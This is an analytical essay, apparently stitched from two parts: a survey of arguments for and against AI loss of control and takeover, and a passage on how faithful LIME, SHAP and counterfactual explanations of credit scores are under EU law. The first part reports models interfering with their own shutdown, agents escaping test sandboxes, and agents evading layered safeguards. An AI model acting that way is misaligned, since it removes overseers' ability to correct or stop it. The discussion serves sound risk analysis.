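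Gallow has the stronger argument about randomly chosen goals, which do not make catastrophe the default. But companies train real agents to complete long tasks. A shutdown interrupts those tasks, so these agents may have more reason to avoid it than Sia does. Companies can also train agents to stop when asked. Researchers cannot work out mathematically which training will have the stronger effect, so they have to test the models. In experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown.

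### Six premises and their product

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into a series of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
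| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

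The probability of the whole chain is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

It moves a good deal when the premises change.

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| Premises 1 and 2 are certain | 10% |
| Premise 3 rises to 80% | 10% |
| Premises 3 and 5 fall to 10% | 0.3% |
| Every premise is 50% | 1.6% |
| Every premise is 90% | 53% |

Anyone who thinks the first two premises have already come true, or soon will, but accepts Carlsmith's other estimates would get a risk roughly twice his figure. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report and runs an organisation that has long warned about AI, put the risk above 77%.

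The chain is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. Someone who expects developers to solve the technical problem will reject premise 3. Someone who expects governments to react after the first disasters will reject premise 5, which is where human correction matters most. The probabilities are personal judgements, and multiplying them does not make them more reliable. Multiplying six probabilities also tends to give a low result, especially if people forget that each one assumes the earlier premises are true. For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, controls have failed badly, so premise 5 deserves a higher probability than it would today. The product also leaves out routes to disaster that bypass these six steps.

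### Losing control without a takeover

Humans could lose control even if no machine seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when they have no vote or their vote counts for little. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, institutions could do well while neglecting the people they once depended on.

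People could lose control through a series of steps that each might look sensible, even if no AI system ever disables an off switch. A company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to listen to wage earners. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. AI companies use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. Eventually, people may be unable to secure even their basic needs.

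Every organisation in this scenario can still turn off its own software, but none does because that might bankrupt a company or leave a country weaker than its rivals. The Singapore Consensus includes such passive handovers in its definition of loss of control. Faithfully explaining each automated decision would not help much, because each one may be fine on its own.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but it moves quickly from weaker influence to permanent powerlessness. People would still have votes, property and the force of law when the process began, and could use them to tax AI companies or guarantee incomes. The comparison with oil is also weaker than it looks. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. That suggests the outcome depends heavily on what people do early.

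### The claim that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make the most extreme claim. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. By superintelligence they mean a machine that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task.

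Developers train AI systems rather than programming their behaviour directly. Training rewards useful behaviour, but the goals a system acquires may be only loosely related to what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. They think very few of the goals a superintelligence might have would be best served by keeping people alive, since people use resources and might build a rival. In their view, it would be clever enough to win any conflict, and methods that had worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system capable of killing everybody.

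The first step is largely correct. The last is also strong, and extends Bostrom's warning that a system that behaves well in tests may stop doing so once it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

The claim about goals is weaker, and the near-certainty depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assign Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 a probability close to 100% for a superintelligence. Gallow, who quotes a similar prediction Yudkowsky made in 2023, shows that not knowing a machine's goals is not enough to justify this much confidence. The comparison with evolution gives a reason to expect some mismatch, but it does not show how large it would be. For example, people use contraception, but most also have children and love them.

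Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence and to monitor the powerful chips needed to build it. They argue that a ban in one country would not protect even that country, because a superintelligence built anywhere else would be just as deadly.

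## The case that fear of runaway machines is misplaced

Many researchers think the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would mean giving up an enormous amount to guard against something unlikely to happen. Some expect people to control capable machines much as they control other dangerous technology. Others doubt that machines will improve explosively or have any reason to seek power.

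### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to advise on how to treat it. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, and Narayanan has since compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution.

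Skeptics of this fear distinguish what a system can do from its power to change the world. A program gains power when people give it passwords, money or machinery, and they can first see how it handles less important work. People would probably never give Bostrom's paperclip machine a factory, because a program that took orders so literally would have botched smaller jobs first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect control to come from many ordinary safeguards. Organisations can audit and monitor a system, install circuit breakers that halt it when it exceeds set limits, and give it only the access its task requires. Most of these work on a black box. None has to be perfect either. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

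0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

But if a trick that fools one safeguard also fools the others, the share is one in ten. Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for worn brake cables, but much less safe when an agent is looking for a way past the safeguards.

Slow adoption should give people time to improve the safeguards. In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan recalled that factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work well. It took 40 years to realise that electricity allowed a different layout, built around the assembly line. He expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI too.

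*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. A more specific problem is that slow adoption protects people from systems society has not yet adopted, but developers run their newest models on their own computers long before society adopts them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. An agent acting against its developer's wishes would not have to wait either.

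They propose to deal with misuse through resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of trying to keep everyone from getting dangerous capabilities. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months, so they think a similar regime for AI would keep weakening. This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone. But resilience usually means recovering from harm and learning from it, so it is less reassuring about a danger that could be irreversible.

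Narayanan does not think people will stay in control automatically. He says it would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, even if the systems had good goals, and he wants laws to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar concern. They fear that institutions will gradually stop needing people, and they are less hopeful than Narayanan that voters and governments will resist competitive pressure.

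### What the view predicts

The normal-technology view makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong, which is one of its merits.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at mass persuasion | AI repeatedly beats teams of experts at either |
| Automating AI research will not suddenly put everyone out of work | Employment collapses soon after a company does it |
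| Organisations will take decades to adapt to AI | Whole industries reorganise around it within a few years |
| For now, no agent can be general-purpose, fully automated and fit for high-stakes work all at once | Such agents do high-stakes work unsupervised and fail no more often than people |

Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises the first prediction, and the others come from Narayanan's keynote. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a chatbot or another person tried to steer their answers. The chatbot was better at talking them into wrong answers, which cost them money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with a bonus at stake, so the result does not refute the prediction about trained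 people.

The last prediction rests on measurements of reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result each time and can tell when it has failed. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can safely use the first agent on the tasks it handles, but not the second. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

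The two middle predictions concern jobs and organisations, and could come true even if the view is wrong about control. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* appeared in May 2026, accepts much of the economic case. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his position, he notes that US unemployment is below 5%, but thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. Steady employment would not rule out such abilities.

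### Can machines improve themselves explosively?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would leave little time for ordinary safeguards. Bostrom describes a model in which machine intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that rapid growth usually levels off. In 1960, researchers extrapolated world population growth and found that the population would become infinite by 2026.

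David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence. He doubts that they would then quickly improve themselves by several orders of magnitude, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive, so companies had to do far more research. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out whether people or machines make them.

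Bottlenecks would also slow them down. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes only about nine times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the job would go only ten times faster. The remaining 10% might be building a chip factory or waiting for experimental results.

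Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues looked for such a bottleneck in the research itself. In *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), they describe giving AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of poor data. When reviews by other AI tools pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two cases are very few, that the judges knew an AI had written the papers, and that their own well-known views could have influenced the study.

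But diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, because better machines also do more research. If each doubling of capability takes d times as much research as the last, but also makes the machines r times as productive at research, then each doubling takes d ÷ r times as long as the one before.

d = 3, r = 2: each doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows

d = 2, r = 3: each doubling takes two-thirds as long, and progress accelerates

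Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so the dispute is about which number is larger. Drug research cannot settle that, because new drugs are not used to discover other drugs. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. That would increase r a great deal, unless limited access to computers held back all those workers.

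Thorstad's evidence that intelligence grows slowly is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds.

He makes a good case against confident predictions that machines will become godlike within weeks. His argument is less reassuring about loss of control in general, because Carlsmith doesn't mention self-improvement in any of his six premises, and Wiener worried only that machines would act faster than people could correct them.

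### Horns, elephants and coffee

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do, but people assume the two go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win power. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, whereas AI systems did not evolve and have only the goals people give them. The link between intelligence and dominance is weak even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, and males fight because only the strongest get to mate.

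This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and wants to rule, but the argument from instrumental goals does not depend on such a wish. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange on Facebook that year. His example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If it were able to disable anyone who might switch it off, its best policy would be to do so, even without any hostility toward them.

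LeCun answered that designers would have to be incredibly stupid to build a powerful machine with such a goal and no safeguards. He compared safeguards to brakes, without which cars would kill people. He also said that people could change the goal of a machine that behaved badly, and that a second machine built to stop it would win. Russell replied that Facebook had already given a powerful system the wrong goal by having it maximise clicks. LeCun thought this example supported his own view, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the goal.

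LeCun is right that people usually correct bad designs, but the Facebook example depends on a system that did not resist correction. He also assumes that engineers can write the safeguard into the machine's goal, which developers of large language models cannot do directly. In 2019 he could fairly add that no AI system was yet autonomous, but that is no longer true, because agents now work for hours without supervision.

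Markets may also shape AI systems in some of the ways evolution shaped animals, by favouring those that win customers, money and computing power. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, compares this with the domestication of animals, because developers can keep docile systems and discard aggressive ones. The comparison supports LeCun's position as long as developers can tell which systems are really docile.

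### Whose behaviour does the fear describe?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explained the fear differently in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He argued that technology executives fear unrestrained machines because they are used to unrestrained companies. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". His example was Elon Musk's imagined strawberry-picking AI, which keeps improving itself and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine behaved like a technology company, pursuing growth at any cost without considering whether its goal made sense.

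Luciano Floridi's *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016) compares belief in a coming superintelligence to a faith. He considered truly intelligent machines logically possible but utterly implausible, and argued that people are the problem because they decide how to use technology. In later work he described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning it can act successfully without understanding anything.

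Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine that wants something, rather than one that knows a lot. It also calls scary stories about AI "the best advertising money can’t buy", because they make AI products seem marvellously powerful.

These diagnoses may explain why the fear spreads, but they cannot show that it is mistaken, because people who project their own faults onto a machine might still be right about it. Chiang's comparison can even support the worry. Russell used it against LeCun, arguing that fossil fuel companies had pursued a fixed goal, profit, and outwitted everyone who tried to restrain them over climate change. If people struggle to correct companies, which depend on human staff and obey at least some laws, they might find it harder to correct machines that need not do either. Floridi's later description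 creates a similar problem for him, because a system that acts effectively without understanding could do a lot of damage, as the Morris worm did.

Chiang and Floridi are more persuasive about responsibility. Companies choose what to build and how fast, and a story about machines seizing power can make those choices seem inevitable.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics who study AI's current effects often also say that talk of extinction helps AI companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023).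 They said the letter ignored harm already under way, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated content, but wanted lawmakers to address what companies were already doing and make them disclose their training data and answer for their products.

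Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one version of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

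This is good evidence that people can start worrying about one danger without worrying less about another. But Gebru and her co-authors were addressing lawmakers, and parliamentary time and research grants are limited even if concern is not. A survey taken just after people read a few headlines also cannot measure how years of coverage affect newspapers or legislatures. Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion has already helped move charitable money from global health to preventing existential catastrophe. If so, attention to one danger has reduced funding for another problem, although people who believe in that danger will think the money well spent.

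The two concerns can also share a remedy. In September, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a bill that would cover both opaque decisions about individuals and systems that could evade human control. Gebru and her co-authors would probably welcome much of that bill.

LeCun also objects that the fear itself hurts people. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and says it has made some high school students depressed. That is a reason to speak carefully about the danger, but it is not evidence about how large the danger is.

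### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

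In two months Trump had gone from denying the danger to saying that it could be managed without strict rules. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

People who doubt that machines will escape human control can favor opposite policies. Trump saw this doubt as a reason to regulate less, while Gebru and her co-authors want companies regulated more. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose emergency restrictions on what companies may release, but they want governments to spend heavily on resilience and say governments have been reluctant to do so.

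LeCun did not change his position after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. Forlini (2026) reported his views on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which developers run such tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A leak explains how the agents got out but not why they left, which is what someone worried about instrumental goals would ask.

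Eleven days later he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. He said current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. These are large exceptions, since AI systems are software. He also said progress would be too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly.

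Narayanan has stated more clearly what would change his mind. In his July keynote, he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through machines that improve themselves. He says he takes the possibility seriously but does not worry much about it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has changed his view more. In the 2019 exchange with Russell and LeCun, he took a middle position, thinking it reasonable to expect a solution but too early to be sure. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) shows him much more alarmed than he was then, though he had already changed his mind by 2023. The head of AI at Meta, LeCun's former employer, warned in November that society must not hand control to a superintelligence, according to Euronews' *Meta-KI-Chef warnt* (2026). That warning may reflect new staff at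 Meta more than people there changing their minds.

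## Do explanations of automated scores describe what the model did?

When a lender turns down an applicant, she wants to know why, and the CJEU says the answer must describe the procedure actually applied to her data. If the model is a black box, the usual method is to run a second program that feeds the model altered versions of her data and records how the score changes. This produces a post-hoc explanation, but she can't tell from reading it whether it accurately describes how the model produced her score.

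### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debts, and the pass mark is 38. An applicant earns €30,000 and owes €14,000, while the average applicant earns €45,000 and owes €4,000. The model gives these scores:

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 50 |
| Hers | Average | 40 |
| Average | Hers | 35 |
| Hers | Hers | 20 |

Assume also that when one figure changes and the other stays fixed, the score moves in a straight line.

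LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), fits a simple model around one case. The program invents many applicants who differ slightly from her, asks the lender's model to score them, and finds the weighted sum that best matches the results. Here it would be

estimated score = 20 + 1 × (extra income) − 2 × (extra debts),

with both amounts in thousands of euros. So for someone in her position, another €1,000 of debt costs about two points. The formula gets worse further away. For the average applicant it gives 20 + 15 + 20 = 55, but the real score is 50. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure the mismatch as

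E[(g(x) − f(x))²],

the average squared gap between the simple model g and the real model f across the invented applicants. A small gap means that g imitates f well near this applicant, even if f works nothing like g inside. Whoever runs LIME also has to choose how different the invented applicants may be, and because the program picks them at random, two runs can give different answers.

SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average among the features. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a formula that game theorists had devised to share winnings among players. The share of feature j is

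φⱼ = Σ [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)],

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. In this example, v(J) is the score when the features in J have her values and the rest have average values. The fraction in front is a weight. With two features both weights are ½, so each share is the mean of two differences:

income: ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 35) = ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−15) = −12.5

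debts: ½ × (35 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 40) = ½ × (−15) + ½ × (−20) = −17.5

Together they add up to −30, exactly the change from 50 to 20. With more features, the calculation soon becomes impractical. The 46 characteristics in Caruana's pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares.

These numbers can't be used to predict how her score would change if only one feature changed, because SHAP splits the joint effect of low income and high debts between the two features. With average debts, she would score 40 and pass. She could easily misread the 17.5 points SHAP attributes to her debts and expect a score of only 37.5, just short of the pass mark.

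A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. With average debts she scores 40 and passes, whereas with average income she scores 35 and still fails. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed such explanations, search for the smallest sufficient change by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is her data, x′ is the altered data, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between x and x′. The program raises the weight λ until the score for the altered data is close enough to 38. She would reach that score by owing €9,000 less.

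She could also reach it by earning €18,000 more. To decide which change is smaller, Wachter and her co-authors divide each one by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. If that is €6,000 for debts and €10,000 for income, the distances are 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 and 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8, and the program shows her the reduction in debts. If incomes typically vary by €15,000, the second distance is 1.2, and it shows her the increase in income. Both answers are true of the model, but which one she gets depends on a definition of distance that she will probably never see.

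None of these explanations would reveal that €10,000 of the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The model used the €14,000 figure, so a perfectly faithful explanation would repeat the mistake. The explanations also don't show whether the rule is fair, or whether people with her income and debts usually repay.

### Pictures that ignore the model

An explanation cannot be faithful if it stays the same when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. The researchers took trained networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. In both tests, faithful maps should have changed a great deal.

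Some maps changed, including those made from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept producing much the same pictures. The researchers pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network at all, produces similar ones. Someone who sees a bird outlined in bright pixels naturally assumes that the network based its output on the bird.

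LIME and SHAP are unlikely to fail this badly on a credit score, because they calculate their output from the model's scores. But passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model somehow, not that it describes the model correctly.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on datasets that included criminal defendants and credit applicants. They checked whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed. They also interviewed data scientists, who had no principled way to settle such disagreements and tended to fall back on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

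LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they answer different questions. Suppose a model takes 15 points off anyone who owes more than €10,000. If LIME generates only hypothetical applicants who owe between €13,000 and €15,000, all of them lose the 15 points, so LIME gives debt a weight of zero. SHAP compares the applicant with an average person who owes €4,000, and gives debt a share of −15. The problem is that the applicant receives only one of these explanations, and the lender chooses it.

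Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who found that tiny changes to the input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. The 2026 paper concludes that explanations that vary arbitrarily across similar cases are worse than none where the law requires consistent reasoning, because they create a false impression of transparency. That goes a little too far, since an unstable explanation may accurately reflect an unstable model. But two neighbours with nearly identical finances would have good grounds to distrust a lender that gave them different reasons. A company acting in bad faith can also design its explanations to mislead.

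### One explanation, many possible models

People may learn less than they think from an explanation, even if it is stable and correctly calculated. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, someone who uses a complete and linear method such as SHAP to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is the sum of two others, the model's explanation is the sum of theirs.

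For example, if a model uses only income, completeness forces income's share to equal the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average. If she scores 40 and the average is 50, the share is −10. One such model might raise her score steadily as she earns more. Another might lower it to 30 if she earned €2,000 more, and raise it only beyond that point. The share is −10 under both models, so she cannot tell from it whether a pay rise would improve her score.

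This proof concerns what is possible within a class of models. If the applicant knew that the lender's model always rewards higher income, she could rule out the second possibility and learn more from the share. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised last month) makes this idea precise by comparing two sets of models. The first set contains every model that fits what a person knows and gives her this score. The second contains only those that also give her this explanation. The explanation is uninformative if the second set can still produce every pattern of scores for other people that the first can. She has then learned nothing she can rely on about how the model scores anyone else, or how it would score her if her data changed.

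They proved results for several methods, including anchors, which are short rules such as "anyone who earns under €35,000 and owes over €10,000 fails". The table shows some of these results for decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions.

| Explanation | Tree with any number of questions | Tree with a known limit on questions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
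| Counterfactual that is merely some point with the opposite outcome | Uninformative | Informative |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest such point | Informative | Informative |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with no exceptions | Informative | Informative |

A decision tree limited to three yes-or-no questions per applicant sorts everyone into at most 2³ = 8 groups, so an explanation for one applicant restricts how the tree can score the others. A tree with no such limit can put every other applicant in a tiny group of their own and give them any score without changing the first applicant's explanation. Collecting any finite number of explanations still doesn't show how such a tree scores the applicants whose scores haven't been explained.

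The result for counterfactuals matters most, because the CJEU suggested this kind of explanation for CK. Finding the nearest point that changes the outcome is hard, so the programs companies use search for a fairly close one, with no guarantee that it is the closest. Günther and colleagues illustrate the danger with a random forest whose decision flips back a small step away from the counterfactual. An applicant told that she would pass with debts of €5,000 might cut them to €4,800 and fail.

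SHAP has another weakness when features are correlated. The common version fixes some of a person's values and fills in the rest from other applicants, so the model may end up scoring a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. No such applicant can exist, but the score still affects the explanation. Günther and colleagues proved that in an extreme case, where two features always have the same value, SHAP can be completely uninformative about a simple class of models.

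These results apply to data in tables, such as credit files, but not to language models' own accounts of their reasoning, which need different tests. The results support Rudin's advice to use a readable model where one works well enough, since post-hoc explanations are reliable under much the same conditions that make them less necessary.

### Marks out of five for the AI Act

European companies still have to choose a method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to help by scoring ten of them. They marked each one from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether it credits only features that mattered, whether it misses any, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how short the result is. They then weighted the properties by how strongly each article of the Act seems to require them, and averaged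 the results for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Their marks and formula give these results for Article 86, the right to an explanation:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME's low score fits its reputation for giving different answers on different runs. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is harder to accept. Suppose an average applicant scores 50. With one applicant's income and average debts the score is 40, with her debts and an average income it is 20, and with both her income and her debts it is 30. SHAP averages the two effects of her income, −10 (from 50 to 40) and +10 (from 20 to 30), and gives income a share of zero, even though she would score 20 instead of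 30 with an average income. The proofs about uninformative explanations also cast doubt on that mark. An exact SHAP value is faithful in that it correctly reports a particular average of the model's scores, but few people who receive one want to know that average.

Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that their marks are rough. They started from ChatGPT's estimates, changed every one after reviewing the literature, and warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking did not change when they varied the legal weights, which is reassuring, but the marks are more doubtful than the weights.

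For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an imaginary credit decision, including one from SHAP. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study is small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews. It also predates the CJEU's ruling, but the ruling does not change how hard a list of SHAP values is to read.

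Most research that tries to connect the law with technical methods fails to do so, according to a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, *Explainable AI for the EU right to explanation* (2026), as reported in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). *An Uninterpretable Right* calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. Since the CJEU's ruling, the GDPR requires companies to give people a faithful explanation, so the common criticism that explanation rights don't require faithfulness, repeated in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, no longer applies to it. However, the most popular explanation tools cannot guarantee faithfulness.

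### Why an explanation seldom proves a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish two ways a rejected applicant might use an explanation. An applicant who accepts that the refusal was correct wants to know what to change, which researchers call recourse, while one who thinks it was wrong wants evidence to overturn it. Most technical research concerns recourse, although the GDPR gives people a right to contest a refusal.

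People usually hope that an explanation will expose something absurd. In one example from Freiesleben and colleagues, LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That looks like an error, and they proved that, under certain conditions, it means the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case. But most models are wrong somewhere, and the estimate for her may still be right. They proved similar limits for counterfactuals and anchors.

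In this best case her intuition is sound, but often it isn't. A counterfactual might show that a 17-year-old would have got the loan at 18, which looks arbitrary to anyone who forgets that minors have limited legal capacity. A very high income can also be a bad sign if it comes from irregular self-employment.

They propose other kinds of evidence, the simplest being proof that a figure in the file is wrong. The applicant should be able to see the data the lender used and test corrected values on the model. If she proves that €10,000 of the debt belongs to someone with the same name, and the model gives her 40 points with the right figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's result. People could also offer evidence that the model never used. For example, a student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software can produce drafts and handwritten notes.

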